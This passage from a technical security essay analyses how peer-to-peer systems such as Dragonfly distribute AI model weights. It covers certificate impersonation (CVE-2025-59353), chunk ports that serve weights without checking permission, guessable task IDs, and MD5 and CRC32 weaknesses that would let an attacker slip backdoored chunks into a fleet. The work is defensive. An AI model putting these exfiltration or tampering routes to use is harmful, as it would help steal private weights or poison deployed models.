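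An attacker at one address could therefore request a certificate for another, such as the address of the seed peer, from which the whole cluster gets its copies. The attacker would also need to redirect the seed peer's traffic, which is often possible on a local network by sending false replies to other machines' address lookups. A host trying to connect to the seed peer would then reach the attacker's machine and complete the handshake without any error, because the certificate authority had signed the certificate, the address matched, and the attacker had the private key. Since the request could list several addresses, one certificate might have been enough to impersonate many hosts.

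Encryption between peers would have been no help here. The connection was encrypted, but the attacker was at the other end of it.

The developers knew that the check was missing. One comment in the code noted that the certificate should be valid only for the peer's own address, and another that the manager should check the name in the request. Płatek and Alws rated the flaw high in severity and low in difficulty, meaning it was easy to exploit. When they reviewed the developers' fixes on 18 August 2023, they marked this one unresolved because the developers had removed the code containing the comments without fixing the vulnerability. Trail of Bits published the audit that September.

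A formal advisory followed two years later, on 17 September 2025. *CVE-2025-59353 Detail* (NVD, 2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists the flaw as fixed in Dragonfly 2.1.0. Fleets that run an earlier version are still exposed.

The advisory rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10, or high. According to the score's components, an attacker needs no account and no help from a user, and the flaw has a high effect on integrity but none on confidentiality. That confidentiality rating is reasonable for public software images but too low for private weights, because an impostor who passes as a member of the fleet can request the model from other hosts, and one who poses as a particular host can receive data meant for that host. Operators who rank repairs by such scores should raise this one if their fleet carries private weights.

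Comparing the requested address with the sender's address, as the audit recommended, fixes the vulnerability but shows only that the sender could receive traffic at that address when the certificate was issued. If any machine on the internal network may apply, an intruder's laptop can still get a valid certificate for its own address, and other peers will accept it as a member. The authority therefore also needs a list of the fleet's machines, or other evidence that the applicant belongs to the fleet.

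Addresses also move between hosts. When an operator replaces a machine, or a cluster restarts a program elsewhere, the new machine or program may receive an address that belonged to another host the day before, and the earlier host's certificate remains valid for that address. Płatek and Alws advised revoking certificates whenever a peer's address changes, which could mean hundreds of revocations a day in a fleet that moves hosts between jobs every night.

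### One certificate for everyone, or one each

Dragonfly now describes a different arrangement that uses cert-manager, a separate tool for Kubernetes, the software many operators use to run programs across a cluster. Cert-manager, which is unrelated to Dragonfly's manager, creates a certificate authority and a server certificate and stores them in a Kubernetes Secret, a protected record that programs in the cluster can load. Dragonfly's clients, manager and scheduler all load the certificate from there.

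As described, this setup appears to use one certificate and one private key for all hosts. This is simpler and avoids the kind of failure seen in CVE-2025-59353, because no component has to judge signing requests from individual hosts. But the handshake then proves only that the other side has a copy of the shared key. A client that connects to the scheduler can't distinguish it from a client on another host that presents the same certificate. An intruder on any host can read the key from disk or memory and pose as the scheduler to every client in the fleet.

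(The extreme case of a shared credential is one that everybody can look up. Dragonfly's manager has a web console for administrators, and it signs their login tokens with a secret key. The default key is the word "dragonfly" in a standard encoding, and the documentation asks operators to change it. If an operator forgets, anyone who has read the documentation can probably forge an administrator's token.)

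With one certificate per host, an intruder can impersonate only the hosts whose keys they have stolen, and a connection log shows which hosts took part in each connection. However, the certificate authority must establish who each applicant is. Before version 2.1.0, Dragonfly issued certificates to individual hosts, but these gave little more protection than a shared certificate because any peer could obtain a certificate for any address.

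SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for identifying programs in a data centre, attempts to solve the applicant problem. It defines certificates for individual running programs, which it calls workloads. The name in each certificate describes the program's role, such as "inference cluster, weights client", so it remains correct when the program moves to another address.

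SPIRE, the best-known software for SPIFFE, issues a certificate in two stages. First, an agent on each host has to prove to a central server that it is running on a machine the operator owns, using evidence such as a signed statement from the cloud provider about the machine or a key locked inside the machine's security chip. Then, when a program on that host requests a certificate, the agent finds out which process is calling, under which user account and in which container (an isolated environment for one program). It gets these details from the operating system rather than from the program. The agent compares them with entries the operator has registered, and the program gets a certificate only for an entry it matches.

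SPIFFE would let a peer reject requests from software on a legitimate host other than the weight-distribution program. If an intruder takes over a log collector on host A and the fleet uses per-host certificates, the collector may be able to read the host's key and then request chunks from host B. With SPIFFE, the collector can obtain only a certificate that names it as a log collector, so B can refuse to send it weights. An intruder who gains full control of host A can defeat this protection, because the SPIFFE agent relies on the host's operating system to identify programs.

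The certificate still doesn't show which weights a host should have. A single distribution client on each host fetches every model the host runs, so the certificate identifies it only as a weights client. SPIFFE also works only with software that can load its certificates. Dragonfly's certificate settings take ordinary files, which a small helper program could keep up to date, but the chunk ports have no certificate settings.

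### Taking a certificate back

An operator who finds an intruder on a host will want the rest of the fleet to stop trusting that host. The certificate authority can't retrieve copies of a certificate it has issued, so operators usually either publish a list of revoked certificates, which every host must consult, or issue certificates that expire soon. Many TLS libraries don't consult a revocation list unless the operator sets one up, so publishing a list may have no effect. Płatek and Alws could not tell how operators of Dragonfly were supposed to revoke or replace certificates, or how to replace the certificate authority's own certificate, and put these to the developers as open questions.

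A shared certificate is especially hard to revoke because rejecting it cuts off every host. The operator must first remove the compromised host from the cluster so that it doesn't receive the replacement key. The operator then generates that key, delivers it to the rest of the fleet and makes the hosts reject the old one. The thief can keep using the stolen key until all of them do.

Routine renewal doesn't achieve the same thing. Under Dragonfly's arrangement, cert-manager renews certificates when two thirds of their validity has passed, which leaves time to retry if a renewal fails. The old certificate remains valid for the final third. If the validity is *V* and a thief copies the current certificate and key at a time *t* after issue, they remain usable for

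*V* − *t*, where 0 ≤ *t* ≤ 2*V*/3.

The thief can therefore use the stolen credential for at least *V*/3 and at most *V*. With certificates valid for 90 days, that is 30 to 90 days, or 60 on average if the theft is equally likely at any time. With certificates valid for one hour, SPIRE's default, the same rule would give 20 to 60 minutes.

Short-lived certificates make revocation lists largely unnecessary, since the authority can stop renewing a suspect host's certificate, but they help less against theft of the weights. At Kraken's example upload limit of 200 MB per second, downloading a 130 GB model from a single neighbour takes under 11 minutes, so a thief with a new one-hour certificate has time to download it five times. Hosts also check the certificate only during the handshake, so a connection opened a minute before expiry can continue afterwards unless the software closes it.

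Short certificate lifetimes mainly protect against an intruder who steals a key to use later or from another machine. An intruder who stays on the host will receive each new certificate, so the operator still has to detect the intrusion.

Short-lived certificates make the fleet less reliable. If certificates last an hour and the authority fails for longer than that, hosts can't open new connections, and the operator can't start new copies of the model. Weights clients could reasonably use certificates that last somewhat longer, such as a day, until the authority is dependable.

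### What encryption costs

The usual reason for leaving chunks unencrypted is speed. CNCF's reviewers thought TLS added too little overhead to justify unencrypted connections in Dragonfly, and they were clearly right at the speeds of Uber's 2019 test. Checking whether this still holds at current speeds requires a calculation.

TLS handshakes take little processor time. Dragonfly's client sets the chunk size by dividing the file into 500 parts and rounding up to a power of two, with a minimum of 4 MiB and a maximum of 64 MiB (a MiB is about 1.05 million bytes). A 130 GB file reaches the maximum and makes 1,938 chunks. Even if a host wastefully opened a new TLS connection for every chunk, and each handshake took a millisecond of processor time, which is a high estimate, the handshakes for the whole download would take about two seconds of processor time.

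Encrypting the data costs more. Most TLS connections use a cipher called AES, for which modern server processors have built-in instructions, and one processor core can typically encrypt a few gigabytes per second. At an assumed 2.5 GB per second, a 130 GB model takes

130 / 2.5 = 52 seconds

of one core's time to encrypt, and about as much to decrypt at the other end. For 200 hosts, that adds up to nearly six core-hours. A fleet of that size has thousands of cores, so the total is trivial.

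The peak load depends on the speed of the link. In Uber's test, where hosts downloaded at 0.3 GB per second, decryption would have used about an eighth of one core. A 200-gigabit-per-second link delivers 25 GB per second, which takes ten cores to decrypt, and ten more if the host is sending chunks at the same rate. That load is noticeable on a host already serving users, but it lasts only as long as the transfer, about five seconds. An operator who doesn't want to reserve the cores can limit the transfer to 5 GB per second. The download then needs two cores and takes 26 seconds. In *InstantInfer*, the whole startup took around 160 seconds for models of this size.

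The work also has to be spread across cores. A program that handles each connection on one core and downloads everything over a single connection is limited to 2.5 GB per second, even on a faster link. Peer-to-peer clients avoid this more easily than most programs because they download from several neighbours at once. Dragonfly's client, for example, fetches up to 32 chunks in parallel.

These figures scale with the assumed speed per core, which differs between processors and ciphers, so an operator should measure it on the fleet's own hardware. Some network cards can take over nearly all of the encryption work from the processor. Hosts that check chunks with a digest already process every byte once. The common hash function SHA-256 runs at a speed broadly similar to AES or slower, so a fleet whose processors can handle checking chunks can generally handle encrypting them too.

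### Encrypting below the application

When the distribution software has no encryption setting, an operator can have the operating system encrypt the traffic. WireGuard and IPsec encrypt whole network packets before they leave the host and decrypt them on arrival, so the distribution software can open ordinary connections and needs no changes. This is the most direct way to protect Dragonfly's chunk ports, or Kraken's traffic between agents if it turns out to be unencrypted.

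WireGuard uses key pairs instead of certificates. Each host's configuration lists the public key of every other host, together with the internal addresses that host may use. A host accepts a packet from a given address only if the packet was encrypted with the key for that address. In a fleet of 200 hosts where any host may contact any other, each host needs 199 entries, and there are 19,900 pairs of hosts. The 2,600 hosts in Uber's test form almost 3.4 million pairs. No one can maintain these lists by hand at that scale, so large fleets need a tool to distribute them, and that tool becomes another target. To revoke a host's access, the operator deletes its key from every other host's list.

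IPsec is older and more complicated than WireGuard. Its hosts can identify each other with certificates, as in TLS, so adding a host doesn't require a new entry on every existing one. IPsec normally uses AES, and several manufacturers make network cards that support IPsec in hardware. WireGuard uses a different cipher, ChaCha20, which performs well without special processor instructions but gains nothing from a processor's built-in support for AES. On links of 200 gigabits per second, IPsec on a suitable network card is probably the better choice. At Kraken's 0.3 GB per second, either is fast enough, and WireGuard is simpler to set up correctly.

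Binding addresses to keys would also have limited the damage from CVE-2025-59353. Even if an attacker had obtained a certificate in the seed peer's name and redirected packets sent to the seed peer's address, the attacker could not have read or answered them, because WireGuard encrypts them with the real seed peer's key. A fleet that uses both WireGuard and certificates therefore doesn't depend entirely on its certificate authority to identify its hosts.

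Encryption at this level can't distinguish between programs on the same host. WireGuard and IPsec normally protect all traffic between two machines, whichever program sent it. If an intruder takes over the log collector on host A and connects to the chunk port on host B, the packets arrive encrypted with the right key from the right address, and B's distribution client can use only the contents of the request to decide whether to send the weights.

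## Who may request which file

A mutual TLS handshake proves that a host belongs to the fleet, but not that it may read a particular model. If a fleet serves a released model, tests an unreleased one and stores models for outside customers, most hosts should have access to only some of these files. The origin usually enforces such rules. For example, according to Madduri, Dragonfly users need an access token to download from a private repository on Hugging Face.

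When 200 hosts each download a file from the origin, the origin checks each host's permission. With peer-to-peer distribution, the origin sends the file once, to the seed peer, and checks only that peer's permission. The distribution software determines whether anything checks the permissions of hosts that download from peers.

### What a chunk request contains

Dragonfly's Vortex protocol gives a clear example, because its requests are short. Each one consists of five fields.

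| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Packet identifier | 1 byte | A random number |
| Tag | 1 byte | The type of message (0 requests a chunk) |
| Length | 4 bytes | The size of the remaining fields |
| Task ID | 64 bytes | Identifies the file |
| Chunk number | 4 bytes | Identifies the chunk within the file |

Dragonfly's *vortex_protocol/lib.rs* (2025), the code that builds these messages, fixes their length at the size of the task ID plus the chunk number, which leaves no room for a password, token or signature. Vortex's three other kinds of request, for files that Dragonfly caches in different ways, use the same format.

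Tags 8 to 253 are unused. Dragonfly's specification suggests that they might later be used for metadata, compression or encryption, and does not mention encryption anywhere else. The developers could use a spare tag to carry a credential, but every peer would need new software because the current code keeps only the header of a message with one of these tags.

Dragonfly lists a peer ID as a required part of each download request to its older client. The ID is only a name, which an intruder can copy or invent, but the serving host could log it. With Vortex, the serving host can identify the requester only from the connection.

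### How a task ID is made

A host must know a file's task ID to request its chunks. Dragonfly (2024) describes three ways the client can compute the ID.

By default, the client hashes the file's URL, the chunk length and two optional labels, the tag and the application. It first removes certain parameters from the URL, including those that storage services use for signatures and expiry times.

Many storage services let the owner of a file create a signed URL, an address that contains an expiry time and a signature made with the owner's secret key. Anyone who has the address can download the file until the address expires. For hosts to share the file, the task ID must leave out the signature. Each signed URL is different, so otherwise 200 hosts with 200 signed URLs would appear to be requesting 200 different files, and the origin would have to send all 26 TB. A user of Mesos, another system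 for running programs on a cluster, reported this problem in Apache Mesos' *MESOS 8250*. The download cache never recognised a file because the signed URL changed each time, so the user asked the developers to make the cache ignore the changing part.

For software images, the client can compute the task ID from a layer's digest instead of its URL. The layer then has the same task ID whichever registry it comes from, which avoids duplicate downloads. This option is on by default in Dragonfly 2.5.0.

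Lastly, the program that requests a download can supply a text of its own, and the client computes the task ID from that.

None of these methods requires a secret. The documentation on pkg.go.dev, an index of Go software, lists similar inputs for the task ID function in Dragonfly's Go code, plus an expected digest.

### Two hosts and one signed URL

Suppose that host A has a signed URL for a private 130 GB model and host B doesn't. B knows the file's ordinary address, perhaps from an old configuration file. The two addresses might end like this:

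A: `/models/weights.bin?Expires=3600&Signature=9f3c`

B: `/models/weights.bin`

After the client removes the expiry time and the signature, the addresses are identical. If the labels and the chunk length also match, A and B compute the same task ID.

A downloads the model in the usual way and now holds every chunk. B can try to get them by two routes.

The simpler route is to request the file through the Dragonfly client on B. Madduri reports that, for model libraries, the client first requests the file's size from the origin and includes the user's token. Without a valid credential, the origin should refuse the request and the download should fail. If the client treats signed URLs the same way, an ordinary program on B can't get the model by mistake. However, the check protects the file only while B runs unmodified software. The client that sends the request and stops the download if it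 is refused runs on B, so an intruder who controls B can replace it.

The intruder can also skip the client and send requests straight to A's chunk port. B can get A's address from the scheduler or try each of the 200 hosts in turn, then request chunk 0, chunk 1 and so on. In Dragonfly's published storage code, the function that reads chunks from A's disk takes a chunk identifier, a task ID and optionally a byte range. If A is still downloading the chunk, the function waits. It then returns the data without checking who sent the request or whether they have permission. B needs to send only about 143 kilobytes of requests to receive all 1,938 chunks of the model.

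The listener, the code that accepts network connections and calls this function, could still contain a check. Version 1.3.8 of the Dragonfly client contains a module named "block_list", which may let an operator refuse certain requests. But the listener can't repeat the origin's check, because B's request contains no credential for the origin. It can reject B only based on B's address or certificate, or on a separate rule the operator has set for the file. The reference configuration shows no certificate settings for the chunk ports.

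B can therefore very likely obtain the chunks whenever it can connect to A. An operator can test this on a particular installation by requesting chunk 0 from a host that should not have access.

The origin's expiry times also lose most of their effect. The example signed URL in AWS's *Authenticating Requests* is valid for 86,400 seconds, or one day. Dragonfly keeps the file for 30 days after the last access, and during that time A can supply it to hosts whose permission expired weeks ago or was removed at the origin.

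### The task ID as a password

One possible defence is that B has to know the task ID. If only those with permission could find it out, the task ID would work as a password for the file. It has 256 bits, so guessing at random is hopeless.

Guessing the inputs to a task ID is much easier than guessing the ID itself. Models in public libraries have public addresses, and internal addresses tend to follow a pattern. An intruder who knows a company's naming habits might combine a thousand folder names, a thousand file names and five labels into five million candidates. One processor core can compute all their task IDs in a few seconds. The intruder would still have to test them on a peer, which is slower and easier to notice.

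A task ID based on a layer's digest is harder to work out, because nobody can guess the digest without having the layer. But digests are meant to be shared. Every software image has a manifest, a short file that lists the digests of its layers, and people copy digests into deployment files, build logs and security reports without treating them as confidential.

Using the digest could also let an insider get around the origin's check without modifying the software. An insider who knows the digest of a private layer could run a small registry that approves requests for that digest and reports the right file size. Requests to the Dragonfly client can specify a registry, so the insider would request the layer through their own. The task ID depends only on the digest, so the scheduler would probably send the client to peers that hold the private layer. The documented rules allow this attack, but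 nobody has reported it, and a check elsewhere in the software might prevent it.

An operator can make the task ID unguessable by putting a long random value in the tag or in the text supplied by the caller. All the hosts with permission then need that value, and the resulting task ID still turns up in many places:

- The scheduler needs it to match hosts with peers. Dragonfly's *Task*, a guide to the web console in version 2.3.0, includes a search by task ID, so administrators can look up files by it.
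- The client returns it to the program that requested the download, in a response header.
- The client's local proxy, whose code Dragonfly publishes, has a field for it in the trace data it records about each download. Operators often send such data to a separate monitoring server.
- Every chunk request contains it, so anyone who can read unencrypted traffic on the chunk port can copy it.

The proxy records the full URL of each request as well as the task ID. If the URL is signed, the record includes the signature, so anyone who reads it before the URL expires can use it to fetch the file directly from the origin.

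Ordinary passwords also leak, but an administrator can change them or cancel one person's access. All the hosts share a file's task ID, which never expires. The operator can change it only by distributing the whole model again as a new task and deleting the old copies. A random task ID is still worth having because it takes almost no effort and stops an intruder who can reach the chunk port but hasn't read any logs or traffic. It is too weak to be the only protection for private weights.

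Two other Dragonfly features look like access control but don't decide who may have which file. The local proxy can require a username and password, but the whole proxy has only one pair, and requests sent directly to another host's chunk port bypass it. Dragonfly's *Task* for version 2.5.0 describes the application label as serving statistics and access control, but the requesting program sets this label itself, so the label alone proves nothing about the program.

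### When membership is enough

If every host in a fleet runs the same model, every member has permission to read it, and a second check for each file could only cause failures. This probably explains why software built to distribute program files inside one company has no such check. DeepSeek's fleet, which served two models, came close to this case.

Letting every member request every file stops being correct when the fleet holds a file that some member shouldn't read. The obvious case is a second model with a smaller audience, such as an unreleased version or a customer's model, but a fleet with only one model can also hold such a file.

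If the hosts that DeepSeek moves to research at night keep their certificates, the researchers and programs using those hosts can request the weights, although their work may not need them. The same applies to any machine, such as a log server or a build machine, that joins the peer network to receive ordinary software.

When an operator splits a very large model across eight hosts, each host needs only an eighth of the weights. If membership is the only rule, an intruder on one of these hosts can request the other seven eighths from its neighbours. Separate rules for each file would limit the intruder to the eighth already on that host.

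An operator can test whether membership alone grants too much access by listing every machine the peers would accept and every private file the peers hold. It does if any listed machine has no use for one of the files.

### Asking the origin before serving

The most direct remedy is for the serving peer to repeat the origin's check. B would send its credential to A with the request, and A would check with the origin whether that credential allows access to the file. The origin's rules would then apply at every peer, so a host that lost its permission at the origin could no longer get the file from peers either.

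If peers ask the origin about every chunk, 200 hosts downloading 1,938 chunks each generate 387,600 questions. If each host downloads from ten neighbours and each neighbour asks once about that host, the total is 2,000. These messages are tiny, but public model libraries also limit the number of requests, and Madduri reports that even users with tokens reach those limits during bursts. He also describes fleets with no outside connection, where an operator loads the model onto the seed peer in advance and peers have no origin to ask.

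A more serious drawback is that A sees B's credential. An intruder who controls A receives a token or signed URL from every host that downloads from A, and can use it at the origin.

### Signed tokens for each file

A fleet can avoid this by having a central service decide who may read what and issue a signed token for each permission. The token would contain the name in B's certificate, the task ID and an expiry time. A would check the service's signature, and check that the name matches the certificate B presented in the TLS handshake and that the task ID matches the one in the request. A could do this without contacting another machine, and a stolen token would be useless without B's private key.

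Storj, a storage network that keeps customers' data on machines with many different owners, works in a similar way. In Storj's code, a client downloads a piece of data using an "order limit", which is a signed permission for that piece, and a private key made for it. The client sends further orders as the download proceeds, each allowing the storage machine to send more. Storj needs this system because the machines' owners are independent of one another and expect payment, so a company's own fleet could use a simpler one.

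Checking a signature takes roughly a tenth of a millisecond, so checking one for every chunk would add only about 0.2 seconds of processor time to the download of a 130 GB model. The harder part is changing the software, because Vortex has no place for a token and the chunk ports would need mutual TLS before A could compare names.

The operator also has to keep the permissions up to date. In a fleet that moves hosts between jobs every night, the service should take the permissions from the system that assigns the jobs. If the service fails for long, new downloads stop, as with short-lived certificates. A very short-lived token can also expire during a download, as a ten-minute token would in an 11-minute download unless peers check it only at the start or the client renews it.

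A separate service is a safer issuer of tokens than the coordinator, even though every host already contacts the coordinator. If the coordinator issued the tokens, an intruder who took it over could grant access to every model.

### A separate peer group for each model

An operator can avoid per-file checks by giving each private model its own peer group, with its own coordinator, seed peer and certificate authority. Only the hosts that run the model belong to the group, so every member may request the model's files. This requires no new software features if the software already supports mutual TLS on every port.

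Dragonfly has a setting that assigns a client to a group of schedulers, but it only determines which schedulers the client contacts. It doesn't stop a host in one group from connecting to the chunk port of a host in another. Keeping the groups separate requires certificates or network rules that block the connection.

Giving each model its own group of hosts works well for two or three sensitive models but badly for fifty, which would need fifty coordinators and fifty seed peers. A host that runs three models needs three clients, which open 21 ports at seven per client. Moving a host to another model requires issuing a new certificate, revoking the old one and deleting the old weights from the disk. Smaller groups also have fewer peers to download from, although that matters little once a group has a few dozen hosts.

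### Chunks that need a key

The operator can also encrypt the model before uploading it to the origin. The peers then distribute the encrypted file like any other, and any member may download it. To run the model, a host must get the decryption key from a key service, which first checks that the host has permission.

A key is 32 bytes long, so 200 hosts need 6.4 kilobytes of keys in total. A central service can easily handle this small, sensitive part of the job while the peers still transfer the 130 GB of weights. The program that runs the model can also request the key instead of the distribution client. If that program has its own certificate, as SPIFFE allows, the key service can give it only the key to the model it runs.

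Encrypting the file, like setting network rules between peer groups, requires no change to Dragonfly's chunk ports. B can still collect all 1,938 chunks from A, but can't read them. An eavesdropper on the chunk port can't read them either, and neither can an intruder who finds a 30-day-old copy on a research machine, unless the machine has kept the key or a decrypted copy.

Each host has to decrypt the model when loading it, which takes about as much processor time as decrypting a TLS download of the same size. The program that loads the weights must support decryption, and it should put the decrypted weights in memory, since writing them to disk would undo much of the benefit.

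Revoking access is harder with encryption than with tokens, because a host can keep the key it has received and the encrypted file is the same for everyone. To shut that host out of future copies, the operator has to encrypt the model with a new key and distribute all 130 GB again, which takes minutes for a fleet of 200 hosts. The operator cannot take back weights that the host has already decrypted.

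## How a host checks that a chunk is genuine

A host can detect an altered chunk by comparing the chunk's hash with a digest that an intruder couldn't choose. Access rules don't provide this protection, because a host that is entitled to a model can still receive altered chunks from a neighbour. Encrypting the file before distribution helps only partly. Some encryption methods detect changes, but every host that runs the model has the same key, so an intruder on one of them can alter a chunk and encrypt it again correctly. The digest check can fail if the hash function is weak or the digest comes from the wrong place, and Dragonfly has had both problems.

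### Two kinds of forgery

Write *H*(*x*) for the digest of some data *x*. A hash function has second-preimage resistance if nobody who is given *x* can feasibly find different data *x*′ with

*H*(*x*′) = *H*(*x*).

This stops an intruder from replacing a chunk of someone else's model, because the replacement would have to match the digest of a genuine chunk that already exists.

A hash function is collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest, even when free to choose both. This matters when the attacker helps produce the genuine file, as an outside supplier or an insider who publishes models does. Without collision resistance, the attacker could prepare a harmless chunk and a backdoored one with the same digest, submit the harmless one for testing, and later send the backdoored one to hosts.

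Collisions are easier to find than second preimages, because *k* inputs form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs and a match in any pair is a collision. For a good hash function with an *n*-bit digest, finding a second preimage takes about 2ⁿ attempts and finding a collision takes about 2ⁿᐟ². SHA-256 has a 256-bit digest, which makes both infeasible. MD5, an older function, has a 128-bit digest and serious design flaws. An ordinary computer can find MD5 collisions in seconds, but finding second preimages is still impractical.

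### What a checksum catches

A checksum is a short value used to detect accidental damage. CRC32, one of the most common, is 32 bits long and takes very little processor time to compute. Random damage leaves it unchanged about once in 4.3 billion cases. When 200 hosts each download a 130 GB model in Dragonfly's 64 MiB chunks, they make 387,600 transfers. Even if every chunk arrived randomly damaged, the chance that CRC32 would miss at least one is about one in 11,000.

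CRC32 gives no protection against deliberate changes, because its arithmetic is linear. In a chunk of a given length, flipping a particular bit flips the same bits of the checksum, whatever else the chunk contains. An attacker can make any change, see which bits of the checksum are now wrong, and calculate which other bits of the chunk to flip to correct them. Four adjacent bytes, the space of two 16-bit weights, are always enough for this correction. A more careful attacker could instead adjust the lowest bit in a few dozen weights. In bfloat16, a common format for weights, that changes each one by less than 1%.

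### One digest for the whole file

In the simplest scheme, the host has a single trusted digest of the complete file. The digest is only 32 bytes, but the host can't check the file against it until it has all 130 GB. A mismatch doesn't show which chunk is bad, so the host has to download the whole file again, which takes 433 seconds at 0.3 GB per second.

Peers serve chunks before they have the complete file, so honest hosts could spread one false 4 MiB chunk to the whole fleet. In that case, 200 hosts would discard a total of 26 TB.

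Calculating the digest also takes time, because SHA-256 has to process a file in order on a single core. At an assumed 2 GB per second, a 130 GB file takes 65 seconds. Chunks arrive out of order, so the host usually has to read the file back from disk to hash it.

### A list of chunk digests

A host can check chunks as they arrive if it has a digest for each one. A chunk of 4 MiB is 4,194,304 bytes, so the model makes

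130,000,000,000 / 4,194,304 ≈ 30,994.4,

or 30,995 chunks. (The earlier figure of 32,500 was for chunks of 4 MB, which are slightly smaller.) With 32 bytes for each SHA-256 digest, the list is 991,840 bytes long, or about 1 MB.

The host gets the list before it downloads any chunks, so it can discard a false chunk before any other host receives it. Replacing that chunk means downloading 4 MiB again, which takes about 14 milliseconds at 0.3 GB per second. The checks are independent of each other, so they can run on many cores at once.

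In version 1 of BitTorrent, the client checks each piece against a list of hashes in the torrent file, a small file that describes the download (blog.jse.li, *Building a BitTorrent client from the ground up in Go*). This catches deliberate poisoning as well as accidental corruption. Each hash is a 20-byte SHA-1 digest, and the list for 130 GB would take 620 kB. A client that has a trusted digest of the list can fetch the list from any peer and check it before use.

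Researchers published a SHA-1 collision in 2017, so version 1 no longer protects against a publisher with enough computing power to prepare two versions of a chunk with the same hash. It still stops an intruder who wants to replace someone else's chunk.

### A Merkle tree

A Merkle tree combines the chunk digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one digest remains. That last digest is the root. For four chunks *c*₁ to *c*₄, with ‖ for joining two values end to end, it is

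root = *H*( *H*( *H*(*c*₁) ‖ *H*(*c*₂) ) ‖ *H*( *H*(*c*₃) ‖ *H*(*c*₄) ) ).

To check *c*₃ against the root, a host needs two more digests: *H*(*c*₄) and the combined digest of *c*₁ and *c*₂. It calculates *H*(*c*₃), combines it with these two in turn, and compares the result with the root. These two digests are the proof for *c*₃. Any peer can supply the proof, even a hostile one, because a false digest would produce a different root.

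For larger files, let *h*(0, *i*) be the digest of chunk *i*. Each higher level of the tree follows from the one below:

*h*(*k* + 1, *i*) = *H*( *h*(*k*, 2*i* − 1) ‖ *h*(*k*, 2*i*) ).

The 130 GB model has 30,995 chunks, which fit into a tree with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 places once blank values fill the rest. The root is *h*(15, 1), and each proof has 15 digests, or 480 bytes. That adds about 0.01% to a 4 MiB chunk. (The software must also keep chunks distinct from pairs of digests, for example by fixing the number of levels. Otherwise an attacker could pass off two joined digests as a chunk.)

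Version 2 of BitTorrent uses SHA-256 and gives each file its own hash tree, with 16 KiB blocks at the bottom. The model has 7.9 million of these blocks, so the tree has 23 levels above them. When a 4 MiB chunk fails its check, the client can request digests from further down the tree, find the false block and download only that block again.

BLAKE3 is a newer hash function with a tree built in. It divides the data into blocks of 1 KiB, and its ordinary 32-byte digest is the root of the tree over them. A host can use the same digest to check the complete file or any part of it, so a program can safely use the start of a file while the rest is still arriving, which is known as verified streaming. A SHA-256 digest of a complete file can be used to check only the complete file, so an operator who has only that digest must check one full copy and then compute a list or tree of hashes from it.

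Storing BLAKE3's whole hash tree for 130 GB of data would take about 8 GB, because the tree has a leaf for every 1 KiB block. Software can instead store only the upper levels and check larger groups of blocks. With 4 MiB groups, the stored part takes 2 MB.

| Scheme | Data needed for checking | When the host detects a false chunk | Amount to download again |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SHA-256 digest | 32 bytes | After all 130 GB | 130 GB |
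| List of SHA-256 digests, 4 MiB chunks | 1 MB before the first chunk | When the chunk arrives | 4 MiB |
| Merkle tree, 4 MiB chunks | 32-byte root, then 480 bytes per chunk | When the chunk arrives | 4 MiB |
| Merkle tree, 16 KiB blocks | 32-byte root, then up to 736 bytes per block | When the block arrives | 16 KiB |

For weights inside a data centre, the list is probably the best choice. It is the easiest to program, and its 1 MB downloads in about 3 milliseconds at 0.3 GB per second. Sending a separate proof with every chunk would total about 15 MB. Trees are worthwhile when the blocks are small, since a list for 16 KiB blocks would take 254 MB.

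### SHA-256 on top of MD5

Dragonfly's older client combined a list with a weak hash function. It computed an MD5 digest for each chunk and then a SHA-256 digest over all of those:

*S* = SHA-256( MD5(*c*₁) ‖ MD5(*c*₂) ‖ … ‖ MD5(*c*ₙ) ).

If an attacker has two versions of a chunk with the same MD5 digest, SHA-256 receives the same input for both and returns the same *S*. The combined digest is therefore only as collision-resistant as MD5.

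Płatek and Alws illustrate this with a peer who creates a harmless software image and a malicious one. Each has two chunks, and the corresponding chunks have equal MD5 digests. The peer shares the harmless image, other users confirm that it works, and the peer then sends the malicious one to a new user. That user finds that *S* matches the expected value. A SHA-256 digest of the image itself would have exposed the switch.

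This attack would work well on model weights. To give two different chunks the same MD5 digest, an attacker typically has to insert hundreds of random-looking bytes in each. Those bytes can be conspicuous in a program, but weights already look random, and a 130 GB model at two bytes per weight has 65 billion of them. The attacker needs a separate collision for every chunk that the backdoor changes, and must insert the extra bytes before the operator publishes the model. An intruder who arrives later would need a second preimage, which is a different chunk with the same digest as an existing one, and MD5 still prevents that.

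Płatek and Alws rated the flaw high in severity and medium in difficulty, though they weren't sure that any real use of Dragonfly depended on collision resistance. They recommended removing MD5 completely, because an attacker might force a host to use it even when a better function was available. They also found a place in the code where Dragonfly imported a file without checking its digest, and a comment listed the check as still to be done. In their August 2023 fix review, they marked the flaw unresolved because none of the developers' changes addressed it.

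The flaw received a CVE number two years later. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59354* (2025), dated 17 September, lists all versions before 2.1.0 as affected and 2.1.0 as fixed, and rates the flaw medium, at 5.3 out of 10. The vulnerability database for Go, the language the older client is written in, also gives 2.1.0 as the fix but marks its entry as unreviewed (Go, 2025). The medium rating seems fair for a fleet that trains its own models and controls who can publish them, but the auditors' rating is more accurate for a fleet that takes weights from outside suppliers.

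MD5 was still named in the project's code after version 2.1.0. According to pkg.go.dev's *digest* (2026), version 2.4.1 still listed it as an available algorithm in January 2026, alongside CRC32, BLAKE3 and SHA-256. But the package no longer had the function for computing MD5 digests that pkg.go.dev's *digest* (2023) shows in version 2.0.9. Most likely the name remained after the code that used it was removed. The newer client, written in Rust, checks chunks with CRC32.

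### What Dragonfly's current client checks

The Rust client's published source code shows what happens when a host downloads a chunk from a neighbour. The request code described here is from version 1.3.4, and the storage code is from version 1.3.7.

1. The host sends the task ID and the chunk number.
2. The neighbour replies with the chunk and a description of it. Gaius, in *docs(tlv): update piece content metadata length*, lists the fields, which include the chunk's number, its position in the file, its length and its CRC32 value.
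3. The host writes the chunk to disk and computes its CRC32.
4. The host compares the two values. If they differ, it reports an error and has to fetch the chunk again. If the neighbour sent no value, the host logs a warning and accepts the chunk.
5. The host records the chunk as finished, together with its CRC32 and the neighbour's ID, and can now serve it to others.

The peer that sends a chunk also supplies its checksum. A hostile peer can therefore alter the chunk as it likes and send the correct CRC32 of the altered version, without having to exploit CRC32's linearity. SHA-256 would not help if the expected hash still came from the same peer. An honest host that accepts the false chunk will pass it on with a matching checksum, so hosts further along can't detect it either.

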